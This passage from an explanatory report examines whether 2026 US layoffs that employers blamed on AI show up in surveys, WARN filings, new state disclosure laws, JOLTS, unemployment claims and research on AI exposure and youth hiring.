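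Misleading explanations can also make the AI count too low. Before employers were so willing to name AI, more of them cited only new technology, and Challenger counted those cuts separately. An employer that fears a union grievance or customer backlash can still replace people with software and call it restructuring.

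## What employers say in surveys and legal filings

A company that announces a layoff is addressing investors, employees and customers. An executive who answers a central bank's survey has a much smaller audience, and the answer won't be published with the company's name. A WARN notice is public, but it goes to a government agency, so lawyers are careful about what they put in it. If employers mention AI in press statements but not in surveys or filings, they may be tailoring their explanations to the audience.

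### What executives report in surveys

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed survey, which covered senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The researchers asked how adopting AI had affected "the number of employees in your business over the past three years", with five possible answers ranging from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%. In the United States, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta put the question to its monthly panel of about 1,000 respondents in November 2025, and 89% reported no effect.

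That leaves at most 11% who could have cut jobs, far fewer than the 60% in the *Harvard Business Review* survey a month later. But those 60% reported cuts made in anticipation of AI, and an executive could truthfully report such cuts while saying that AI already in use had eliminated no jobs.

To estimate an average effect, Yotzov and colleagues counted every small change as 2.5% and every large one as 7.5%. By this measure, AI had reduced employment at US firms by 0.09% in three years. US private employers have roughly 135 million employees, so 0.09% is about 120,000 jobs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas had recorded 71,825 job cuts that employers attributed to AI by the end of 2025.

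The survey's estimate is rough because it counts a firm that lost one employee in 500 to AI as having lost one in 40, and because gains at some firms offset losses at others. The survey doesn't contradict Challenger's count, since job losses on that scale are too small for it to rule out.

Respondents to the Atlanta Fed's survey had little reason to exaggerate AI's effects, since they are not paid and the bank's staff check who they are. Executives seem to talk about AI differently in public. Mark Ma's team analyzed about 10,000 transcripts of earnings calls with investors and found the tone about AI consistently optimistic, Fortune reports. In the Atlanta Fed's survey, 91% of executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity. These are mostly different executives, because Ma studied listed companies and the Atlanta Fed surveys firms of all sizes, but the contrast is consistent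 with executives adjusting their message to investors.

The Census Bureau has a much larger sample. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey goes to hundreds of thousands of businesses, and it has twice asked how the use of AI affected "this business's total employment" in the previous six months. The economist Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, gives both sets of results:

| Census survey | AI increased employment | AI decreased employment | No change |
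|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to February 2024 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 94.6% |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 95.7% |

Weighting the answers by employment makes little difference. At least 92% reported no change in every sector except information, which includes software publishers. That fits Challenger's data, in which the cuts attributed to AI are concentrated in technology.

About a tenth of AI-using firms told the Census Bureau that AI performed a task an employee used to do. Among those firms, the share in which AI had taken over "a large number" of tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1% between the two surveys, though such firms were still less than 1% of all AI users.

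Both surveys came too early to cover most of the 112,713 cuts. About 100,000 of those cuts came in March 2026 or later, after the Census Bureau had finished asking its questions.

### Surveys from later in 2026

The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey of firms in New York and northern New Jersey, conducted after the spring peak in AI-attributed cuts. Among service firms that used AI, 4% had laid off workers because of it in the previous six months. No manufacturers had. A year earlier, the New York Fed (2025) found that 1% of service firms had made such layoffs, down from 10% in 2024.

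These are percentages of AI users, and the number of users has grown quickly. Multiplying by the share of firms that use AI gives the percentage of all service firms:

| Survey | Service firms using AI | AI users that laid off workers because of AI | Share of all service firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| August 2025 | 40% | 1% | 0.4% |
| August 2026 | 61% | 4% | 2.4% |

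By this measure, AI layoffs were several times as common in 2026 as in 2025, but no more common than in 2024. The New York Fed does not say how many firms answered, and part of the swing from 10% to 1% to 4% is probably noise, but the rise since 2025 is in the same direction as Challenger's count.

About 15% of the service firms that used AI had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, 13% had hired more, and just over a third had retrained staff.

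Firms seem to expect more AI layoffs than they carry out. According to Quartz's *Fed finds AI isn't rapidly replacing jobs yet*, 13% of AI-using service firms expected AI to influence layoffs within six months. About as many had expected this the year before, but only 1% later reported any. This comparison can miss layoffs, because the New York Fed asks each August about only the previous six months. A firm that predicts layoffs in August and makes them in November won't report them the following August.

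Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Leads to Retraining, not Replacing, Workers* (2025) cites a Dallas Fed survey in which 10% of executives said AI had decreased their need for workers. The New York Fed's figure for layoffs that year was 1%. The surveys cover different regions, and a company can need fewer workers without laying anyone off.

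Finance chiefs expected a larger effect in 2026 than Challenger has counted. Baslandze and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 of them between November 2025 and January 2026. Their answers, weighted to match US firms by size and industry, imply that AI would reduce employment by a little under 0.4% in 2026. In the private sector, 0.4% of employment is about 540,000 jobs, nearly four times the 142,393 cuts that Challenger had attributed to AI by the end of November. Employers could make much of that reduction by leaving jobs unfilled, which they don't have to announce. The survey result is also a forecast, and employers have overestimated AI's effect on headcount before.

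According to *The Fed Just Found AI Is Starting to Cost Jobs* (Ehsan, 2026), the Federal Reserve's regular report on business conditions found in October 2026 that AI was starting to reduce employment in five of the Fed's 12 districts. The Fed compiles the report from conversations with local businesses, so accounts from a few employers may be enough for a district to be included.

Some managers have told pollsters that they stress AI when explaining layoffs because it sounds better than a shortage of money. This would be the most direct evidence of AI washing, but such polls are often of poor quality. People can easily pose as managers in paid online surveys, and Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which up to 80% of participants in such surveys were impostors. Even a real manager may have had no part in writing the company's announcement. Managers who stress AI may also be emphasizing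 the most flattering of several true reasons rather than inventing one.

### New York's question about AI

Since 2025, the WARN form that large employers file for layoffs in New York State has included a question about whether automation or AI contributed. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that no notice had cited AI in the year since the change. It is unclear when that year ended, and it may not include the spring peak.

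Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) lists 22,620 announced job cuts in New York from January to July. If employers there blamed AI for 23.6% of cuts, the national share, that would be about 5,300 cuts, probably enough to expect at least a few notices to mention AI. But New York's share may well be lower, because many of the technology companies that blamed AI are on the West Coast.

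Giella writes that either AI isn't driving layoffs or employers aren't reporting the reason accurately. Employers may also be reading the question narrowly. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer who runs the consultancy Guardian HR, told her that without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". A company could truthfully say that automation did not contribute if it cut jobs to pay for data centers, or because it expects AI to do the work in two years.

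Employers also have little to gain by ticking the box. Ticking it could attract reporters or help a union with a grievance, while outsiders would struggle to prove that a blank box was wrong. A ticked box would be much stronger evidence than a blank one, since few employers would accept that trouble unless AI had played a part.

The form also misses small layoffs and jobs that employers leave unfilled. New York requires a notice only when at least 25 people lose their jobs. The state's best-documented dispute over AI and layoffs is about Montefiore's dismissal of twelve nurses, which would not have required a notice.

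### How the sources can disagree and all be right

Suppose an economy has 999 firms with 50 employees each and one firm with 10,000. The large firm has 25 offices of 400 people. It cuts 40 jobs at each office and blames AI, and no other firm changes its headcount.

| Source | Result |
|---|---|
| Challenger's count | 1,000 AI-attributed cuts |
| Survey that counts every firm equally | 99.9% of firms report no effect |
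| Survey weighted by employment | Firms with 83% of all employees report no effect |
| Federal WARN notices | None, because no office loses 50 people |

All of these results are correct. They differ because Challenger counts jobs, surveys count firms or weight them by size, and WARN notices depend on how many people lose their jobs at one site.

Company size explains at most part of the gap in the real data, since weighting by employment barely changes the Census results. Companies that blame AI are also rare. Duarte's list of AI layoffs names only 37 companies worldwide for 2026, so a panel of 1,000 US executives could easily include nobody from those companies.

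The period a survey covers also matters. If a Procter & Gamble executive had been surveyed about the previous three years in the week the company announced its plan for 2030, the executive could have truthfully answered that no jobs had been lost to AI, even though Challenger counts such plans as soon as they are announced.

Finally, the sources define job loss differently. A company that uses AI to replace 100 clerks and then hires 100 engineers would report no change in total employment in a survey, but Challenger would count 100 cuts if the company announced them. The finance chiefs surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues expected a similar shift, with routine clerical work falling by more than two percentage points as a share of employment over three years and technical and other jobs partly making up for it. A company like Salesforce that leaves support posts empty would report lower employment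 in a survey, but Challenger would count no cuts if the company announced no layoffs.

The low numbers in surveys don't prove that employers who blame AI in public are misleading people. A better test would compare what the same employer told different audiences about the same layoff. Outsiders can't do this with confidential surveys, but they can with WARN notices if the forms include a clear question and employers have to answer it.

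### New laws on reporting AI layoffs

Several states have begun to require such answers, and Congress is considering a national version.

| Measure | What employers must or would report | Who receives it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's WARN question | Whether automation or AI contributed to a layoff | State labor department | In use since 2025 |
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | Whether a reduction in staff is connected to AI or other technological change | State labor department | In force since October 2026 |
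| California's SB 951 | Whether AI or other automated technology caused a mass layoff, relocation or termination | Employees and the state's Employment Development Department | Signed; takes effect in July 2027 |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | How AI affects hiring and business practices | State government | Passed the legislature in June; still unsigned in early September |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | AI-related layoffs | US Department of Labor | Pending in Congress |

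California's law should provide a better test than New York's form has. Challenger recorded about four times as many announced cuts in California as in New York through July, and many of the technology companies that blame AI are based there. Giella reports that California will also have to publish a quarterly summary of technological job losses.

But the law has no new penalty for hiding AI's role. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it leaves the state's existing penalties, 60-day notice period and size thresholds unchanged, according to the law firm Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. Employers must make the disclosure when AI or other automation "caused" the layoff. A company with several reasons for a layoff could argue that AI did not cause it, even if AI made it larger.

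New York's proposed AI Labor Information Act would cover more than layoffs. Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) says that businesses with more than 50 employees might have to file annual reports. These reports could reveal companies that use AI to shrink without dismissing anyone, which WARN notices do not. The bill's sponsors, Senator Michelle Hinchey and Assemblyman Harry Bronson, went to Rochester with labor leaders to urge Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reports that lawmakers were still pressing her on 4 September. Giella does not mention the bill in her December article on state rules, so it had probably not become law by then.

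Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the federal bill in 2025, and three House members followed with their own version in June 2026. Companies and federal agencies would report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the House sponsors, says the data would also cover changes in hiring and retraining. Giella mentions no penalty for companies that fail to report or give a false reason. Both versions will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

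A national count of this kind would provide an official figure to compare with Challenger's, but it would still depend on employers' judgment of what AI caused. If the Department of Labor did not define "AI-related", one company might include jobs it cut to pay for AI while another counted only jobs it had replaced with software.

Reporting rules could also make employers more guarded in public, which Andy Challenger warned would "make tracking the impact of AI on jobs more opaque". If a company blames AI in a press release but not on a legal form, unions and reporters can point out the contradiction. The company can avoid this by naming AI in both places or in neither, and leaving it out of both is usually safer.

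Employers had not generally stopped blaming AI for job cuts by November 2026, when the number of cuts attributed to it rebounded. But California's law was not yet in force, and neither Procter & Gamble nor Allstate is based there. A better test will come after July 2027. If technology companies keep cutting jobs at the same rate but stop mentioning AI, the law will be a more likely explanation than a change in what AI can do.

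## Whether the layoffs appear in labor statistics

In October 2026, Lightcast economist Elena Magrini disputed the claim that AI was replacing workers en masse, telling *Human Resources Director* that "we are not seeing that in the labor data". The article's headline, which ends "but the labor data isn't buying it", goes further than she did. The 112,713 cuts were less than 0.1% of US jobs, so AI could have caused all of them without replacing workers en masse.

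Magrini made the remark in a written statement, and the article gives no dataset, period or measure to support it. Her view deserves some weight because she works with labor data, but readers can't check it without figures. Public government statistics on layoffs and unemployment allow a better test.

### What Lightcast's data can show

Lightcast is best known for its database of online job advertisements. It collects them from thousands of websites, removes duplicates, and uses software to identify each one's occupation, skills, pay and employer. It also collects workers' online career profiles. Its July 2025 report *Beyond the Buzz* drew on more than a billion advertisements and found that those asking for AI skills offered 28% more pay on average, and that about half of them were for jobs outside information technology and computer science. These advertisements are useful evidence of the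 skills employers want but provide little evidence of whom they dismiss.

Lightcast's own data are much better suited to studying recruitment than layoffs. Lightcast can probably detect within weeks that a company has stopped advertising for support agents, but a company might dismiss 500 agents without changing its advertisements at all. Career profiles come closer to recording a layoff, because people eventually add an end date to their old job. But they may wait months, and they rarely mention whether they quit or lost the job. Magrini may also have been thinking of official statistics when she referred to "the labor data".

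### About one AI-attributed cut for every hundred layoffs

The 112,713 cuts average about 16,100 a month from January to July. JOLTS, a government survey of about 21,000 randomly sampled workplaces, estimates total US layoffs and discharges. The July edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) puts that total at an average of 1.72 million a month from April to July. The cuts blamed on AI equal about 0.9% of that average, and about 1.0% of the October estimate of 1.6 million reported in webindia123's *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* (2026).

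The percentage varies a lot from month to month:

| Month in 2026 | AI-attributed cuts | Layoffs and discharges | Cuts as a percentage of layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 21,490 | 1,667,000 | 1.3% |
| May | 38,579 | 1,761,000 | 2.2% |
| June | 14,029 | 1,785,000 | 0.8% |
| July | 10,970 | 1,666,000 | 0.7% |
| October | 1,265 | 1.6 million | 0.1% |

These percentages are not strictly shares, because some AI-attributed cuts never enter the official estimate. JOLTS covers jobs in the 50 states and the District of Columbia and counts people when they leave the payroll, so it excludes announced cuts to jobs abroad and to posts that are already vacant. It also includes many dismissals that nobody would announce, such as firings for misconduct and the end of seasonal jobs.

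The 1% is calculated without regard to cause, so it is compatible with AI having caused all of the cuts or none of them. If AI caused every one, and all of the workers were in the United States and left the payroll promptly, average monthly layoffs without AI would have been about 1,704,000 instead of 1,720,000. If employers would have made the same cuts anyway and merely used AI as an explanation, layoffs without AI would still have been 1,720,000.

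The cuts that employers blamed on AI would be hard to notice in monthly layoff estimates. Estimated layoffs fell by 119,000 between June and July 2026, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics described them as "little changed". That one-month change was larger than the 112,713 cuts employers had blamed on AI in seven months.

AI's effect could also be larger than 1%, because employers don't announce most layoffs, and some employers that do announce them may prefer not to mention AI. If AI had caused another 50,000 unannounced layoffs a month, they would make up about 3% of the official total, and no one could detect them from that total alone.

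### Official figures to early December 2026

The official statistics rule out a general wave of layoffs. Layoffs and discharges were 1.6 million in January, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and 1.6 million again in October. October's number was 324,000 lower than a year earlier, webindia123 reports. Part of that drop reflects a high starting point, since announced cuts reached 153,074 in October 2025. But the layoff rate in October 2026 was 1% of employment, which *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) describes as near historic lows.

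Initial jobless claims fell to 181,000 in Thanksgiving week, the fewest since May 1969, according to ABC News' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026). The country had fewer than half as many jobs in 1969, so claims are now much lower relative to employment than they were then.

Thomas Simons, chief US economist at the financial firm Jefferies, called the number "difficult to trust" because seasonal adjustment is unreliable around Thanksgiving. But the four-week average was 194,000, and claims had not exceeded 230,000 in any week of 2026. Claims were also low in the months that the 112,713 figure covers, falling to 187,000 in the week ending 18 July, at the time the fewest since September 1969 (Ott, 2026, *US filings for unemployment aid fall to 187,000 last week*).

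Unemployment claims are no better than JOLTS at detecting a group as small as the workers in Challenger's AI category. If every worker counted in the 112,713 cuts had applied for benefits, they would have added about 3,700 claims a week. Claims fell by 22,000 in that one week of July. Many dismissed workers don't apply. Claims run at about 200,000 a week, or some 870,000 a month, which is roughly half the number of layoffs and discharges. Severance pay can also delay a claim, and large technology companies tend to offer more of it than most employers.

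The November jobs report, published on 4 December, showed that payrolls shrank by 6,000 when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and revisions removed 78,000 jobs from the September and October figures, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) lists revised gains of 3,000 in September and 144,000 in October.

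*US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs in November, transportation and warehousing 13,000, and government 12,000. This pattern doesn't look much like AI replacing office workers. Even these losses may be mostly noise, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics judged that employment in all major industries showed little or no change (Newsroom America, *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%*, 2026).

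Unemployment fell from 4.1% in October to 4.0% in November, but only because people left the labor force, which counts everyone who has a job or is looking for one. The labor force shrank by about 178,000 to about 172 million, of whom 6.9 million were unemployed. If all 178,000 had stayed and looked for work without finding any, unemployment would have been 4.1%.

Rainey reports that the labor force shrank by 1 million over the year. Counting all of those people as unemployed would give an unemployment rate of about 4.6%. Some of them could have lost jobs to AI and given up looking for work, but retirement and lower immigration are likelier explanations for most of the fall. JOLTS also counts layoffs even when the people laid off leave the labor force, so it would include a programmer who was dismissed and retired the next day.

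Few employers are dismissing people, but few are recruiting heavily either. Economists call this a low-hire, low-fire labor market. It is strong evidence that AI had not put millions of Americans out of work by late 2026, but weak evidence about whether it had eliminated 112,713 jobs.

### Looking where the cuts should be

A national total can hide an increase in one industry. Most of the AI-attributed cuts very probably came from technology companies. JOLTS counts their workers mainly under information, which includes software publishers and social media companies, and under professional and business services, which includes computer consultancies, corporate headquarters and many outsourced call centers. Finance and insurance also has a great deal of office work that AI can do or assist with.

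The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives layoffs by industry for July 2025 and for April to July 2026. April to July 2026 is a good period to examine because employers blamed AI for 85,068 cuts in those months, three-quarters of the 112,713.

| Industry | Layoffs and discharges, July 2025 | Monthly average, April to July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 39,000 | 48,000 | +24% |
| Professional and business services | 423,000 | 460,000 | +9% |
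| Finance and insurance | 37,000 | 26,500 | −28% |
| All other industries | 1,273,000 | 1,185,000 | −7% |
| Total | 1,772,000 | 1,720,000 | −3% |

Layoffs rose in the two industries that employ most technology workers while they fell in the rest of the economy, which may be a faint sign of the AI job cuts. But a single month is a poor baseline, and layoffs fell in finance. One of the two industries, professional and business services, also includes cleaners, security guards and temporary workers, whose layoffs could account for all of its increase.

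The information industry is a clearer case, with about 37,000 more layoffs from April to July than it would have had at the July 2025 pace. Even if AI caused all of those, they equal less than half of the 85,068 cuts that employers blamed on AI in the same months. Some of the other cuts will have been in different industries or outside the country, and employers may not have carried out some of them by July.

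The timing of layoffs in the information sector also doesn't match the announcements. Layoffs fell from 55,000 in April to 44,000 in May, when AI-attributed cuts peaked. They rose to 54,000 in June, then fell to 40,000 in July, almost the same as a year earlier. A 60-day notice period would move some of the cuts announced in May into July, which makes the July figure harder to explain.

Layoffs in the information industry rose by 25,000 in October, webindia123 reports, although employers blamed AI for only 1,265 cuts that month. Technology companies had announced 10,799 cuts for all reasons in September, too few to explain the whole rise. The rest could be unannounced layoffs, delayed cuts from the spring, or sampling error.

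Sampling error is a serious problem in an industry as small as information. In July, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimate of layoffs there fell by 14,000, more than the number of job cuts blamed on AI nationwide that month. Yet the bureau named only finance and insurance as having had a decrease in layoffs.

The companies that announce AI layoffs are mostly large, but there is no sign of an increase in layoffs at large workplaces. Private workplaces with 1,000 or more employees had 136,000 layoffs in July 2025. They averaged the same number per month from April to July 2026, with 157,000, 122,000, 135,000 and 130,000. But JOLTS classifies workplaces by the number of employees at each site, so when a company with 50,000 employees cuts jobs at an office of 400, those layoffs count toward the total for medium-sized workplaces.

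### Comparing occupations by AI exposure

Comparing industries is a crude way to look for AI's effects, because software companies employ receptionists and hospitals employ programmers. Economists therefore often compare occupations by their AI exposure score, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or assist with. If AI is displacing people, unemployment should rise more among those whose last job was in a highly exposed occupation.

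The possible effect of AI is how much more unemployment rose in exposed occupations than in the others, provided that nothing else affected the exposed occupations at the same time. For example, unemployment might rise from 2.5% to 3.2% in exposed occupations and from 5.0% to 5.4% in the others. The exposed group still has the lower rate, but its rate has risen by 0.3 percentage points more.

The Budget Lab at Yale University, a policy research center, published one of the best-known studies of this kind with the Brookings Institution in October 2025. Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and their colleagues first measured how quickly the US mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Their index is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the original mix. If a country had ten workers, and one clerk became a nurse, the index would be 10%.

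They compared this with the same measure for the periods when computers and the internet spread, starting in 1984 and 1996 respectively. The mix had recently changed only about one percentage point faster than it did in the internet period, and the change had begun before ChatGPT could have had much effect.

The Yale team also looked at unemployed people. On average, AI could do about 25% to 35% of the tasks in their previous occupations, whether they had been out of work for a few weeks or more than six months, and this share showed no clear upward trend. If AI had been pushing out workers whose tasks it could do, the share should have risen as more of them became unemployed. However, the data ended in the summer of 2025, when employers had blamed AI for only about 10,000 cuts so far that year, so the finding applies to an earlier labor market with weaker AI.

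By contrast, Serdar Ozkan and Nicholas Sullivan at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found in August 2025 that unemployment rates had tended to rise more since 2022 in broad occupational groups with greater exposure to AI. The correlation was 0.47. Exposure only describes what AI could do, so they repeated the comparison with a survey of how much each group used generative AI, and the correlation rose to 0.57.

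The pattern is real, and it is stronger for actual AI use, as one would expect if AI were responsible. But comparing broad groups gives few data points, and computer occupations, which have both high exposure and a large rise in unemployment, strongly influence the result. Those occupations also went through the hiring boom of 2020 to 2022 and the later rise in interest rates. The unemployment rate can also rise without more layoffs if unemployed people take longer to find work.

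Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization in Washington, got nearly the opposite result in the same month. They divided workers into five equal groups by exposure to AI and found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by about 0.3 percentage points in the most exposed group and about 0.9 in the least exposed. The studies used different exposure scores and grouped occupations differently. If reasonable choices like these can reverse the result, any effect on unemployment by mid-2025 was probably small.

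In a March 2026 study, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, tried to improve the exposure scores by combining estimates of what AI could do with records of what people used the company's Claude models for. They gave more weight to uses in which the AI did the task instead of assisting with it. They found no systematic increase in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this subject, and its records cover only its own products, but its score reflects replacement more closely than one based on what AI could theoretically do.

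The Federal Reserve's October report on business conditions, which draws on employers' accounts, found that AI was starting to reduce employment in some districts. The report is newer than any of these studies and came out after AI-attributed cuts peaked. However, it doesn't compare workers exposed to AI with unexposed workers, and employment can fall because employers leave jobs empty as well as because they lay people off.

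Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs reached a similar judgment to Magrini's in their outlook for 2027, published in November 2026. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports their view that an "AI-driven layoff wave" had not yet arrived. They expected hiring and layoffs to stay low through 2027 and AI to displace more people in later years. Their forecast was for the whole economy, so it is consistent with AI having already eliminated many jobs at particular companies.

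### Effects too small or too slow to appear

Massenkoff and McCrory estimated that their comparison could detect a difference in unemployment of about one percentage point. A quarter of US workers is about 40 million people, so a rise of one point in the most exposed quarter would mean 400,000 more unemployed. If all 112,713 AI-attributed cuts had fallen on that group, and nobody had found another job, its unemployment rate would have risen by less than 0.3 points, an increase the study could have missed.

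Many of those workers will have found other jobs, which makes the effect even smaller. In August, CBS News' *Job cuts plunge to a 2-year low despite AI fears, economic shocks* (2026) quoted an economist who thought recently dismissed workers were finding jobs as fast as the economy created them. A support agent who loses a job to AI in May and starts a worse-paid one in June may never appear in the unemployment figures. JOLTS would record the dismissal but not the lower pay.

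Payroll figures can also obscure job losses because they combine them with gains. Rainey credits investment in AI with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November, the month when employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts. The people building equipment for data centers are seldom former customer service workers. Irwin reports that openings also rose in October, by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. These increases are evidence against the view that AI is emptying offices, but engineering openings do little to help clerks who lost their jobs.

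Exposure scores add their own errors. They usually give everyone in an occupation the same number, whether or not their employer has bought AI. If AI raises the layoff rate by two percentage points at companies that use it intensively, and those companies employ a tenth of an occupation's workers, the rate across the occupation rises by only 0.2 points. A high score can also mean that AI makes workers more valuable, as when it helps an accountant serve more clients. Averaging the workers AI helps with those it replaces can produce a result near zero even if both effects are large.

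Older AI exposure scores are a particular problem in 2026. Researchers who rated occupations by what a chatbot could do in 2023 had no reason to give much weight to agents that carry out long tasks on their own. If an outdated score puts newly exposed occupations in the comparison group, AI affects both groups, and the difference between them understates its effect.

Announced cuts can also take years to appear in labor statistics. Procter & Gamble's plan runs to 2030, so most of its cuts could not have appeared in the JOLTS or unemployment figures available in early December 2026. Employers that shrink by not replacing people who leave will never add to the layoff count, and measuring the effects on hiring and young workers requires different data.

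Goldman Sachs economists described a longer delay. In past recessions, they wrote, employment in routine occupations dropped sharply, especially after a productivity boom, and did not recover. A company may keep more clerks than it needs with its current software while business is good, then dismiss the extra ones when sales fall and never replace them. If AI follows that pattern, the low layoff figures of 2026 partly reflect the absence of a recession. AI's effect would also be hard to isolate during a recession, because layoffs would be rising for other reasons too. Better evidence would come a year or two later, if employment recovered in other occupations but not in those where AI could do the work.

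## Whether AI is reducing hiring instead

Counts of job cuts don't include jobs that employers would once have filled but now leave empty, or entry-level workers they decide not to hire. If AI lets a company operate with fewer people, hiring less is usually cheaper than laying people off and attracts less attention. AI could therefore affect employment mainly by reducing hiring.

### How a company can shrink without a layoff

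Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and 150 of them quit or retire each year. It normally hires 150 replacements. After adopting AI, it hires only 50 and ends the year with 900 employees.

The company has dismissed nobody, so it pays no severance and files no WARN notice, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas has no job cuts to count. The 100 missing jobs don't add to layoffs and discharges or to initial jobless claims. They affect only the figures for hiring and total employment, where they are hard to tell apart from the effects of a weak economy.

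Reduced hiring is likely to affect young workers first. About a quarter of workers aged 22 to 25 turn 26 each year, so a company that stops recruiting people under 26 will have about a quarter fewer workers in that age group after one year, even if none of them leave.

Salesforce, Klarna and Meta have left posts unfilled while investing in AI. In the New York Fed's August 2026 survey, service firms that used AI were nearly four times as likely to have hired fewer people as to have laid workers off because of it. But almost as many had hired more people as had hired fewer, so the survey is not evidence of a large net fall in hiring.

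### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence of a fall in hiring comes from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed a fixed set of those clients from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. It ranked occupations by AI exposure, divided them into five groups and compared workers of the same age across the groups.

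Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations had 89 at the end and the others had 110. The headline result is that employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the others, since 89 is 19% less than 110.

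The 19% shortfall is up from 15% in July 2025 by the same measure. Earlier versions of the study gave 13% and then 16% as their main results, but those figures aren't comparable with these because they came from a method that adjusted for changes at each firm.

Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall, and in the two most exposed groups employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. The gap arose from hiring rather than dismissals. Young workers left their jobs less often than before, and departures fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the others. A gap in hiring is consistent with the low layoff figures of 2026, because employers can recruit fewer beginners without dismissing more people.

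Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of Claude use. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly have the AI do the task, and did not fall in the same way where they mainly use AI to help with their own work. This pattern is a reason to suspect AI in particular, since other causes, such as higher interest rates, would not obviously produce it.

They then tested other explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in some other respect. The table shows the change in young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed fifth, at firms ADP had followed since 2018.

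| Adjustment | Relative change, November 2022 to June 2026 | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Adjusting for interest rates and remote work makes little difference to the estimate, but adjusting for education halves it, and its margin of error then includes zero. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Or the adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect, because AI is good at the kind of written knowledge that people learn at university. These explanations are hard to separate with the data because none of the least exposed occupations employs many graduates. However,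 a gap also appears among occupations in which fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, so trouble among graduates can't be the whole explanation.

A more serious problem is that between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which was too imprecise to rule out zero. The two sources give similar gaps for professional services, information and finance, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. The difference is mainly in education, health care and public administration, and a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of it. ADP's clients are also larger than the average employer, and a study of a fixed set of firms can't count beginners who found work at new ones. The 19% figure is therefore good evidence about many large employers but probably too high for the whole country.

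Another Census Bureau source, *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), supports the general pattern. It used administrative records that link employers to their workers, and compared industries in each state instead of occupations. It found that in the most AI-exposed fifth of those industries, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer people.

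### Whether the companies that adopt AI hire fewer beginners

Exposure scores describe occupations, so they can't show whether the companies that use AI are the ones that have stopped hiring. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) examines this using LinkedIn résumés from 65 million workers at about 281,000 US firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, making up 3.7% of the sample but about 16% of the jobs.

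From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at firms that adopted AI and at other firms. Within six quarters of the start of 2023, it had fallen by about 9% at adopters relative to other firms, according to the paper's May 2026 version. Senior employment at adopters continued on its earlier trend. The junior decline was steepest in occupations exposed to AI, and adopters' junior job ads became less likely to mention tasks that AI can do.

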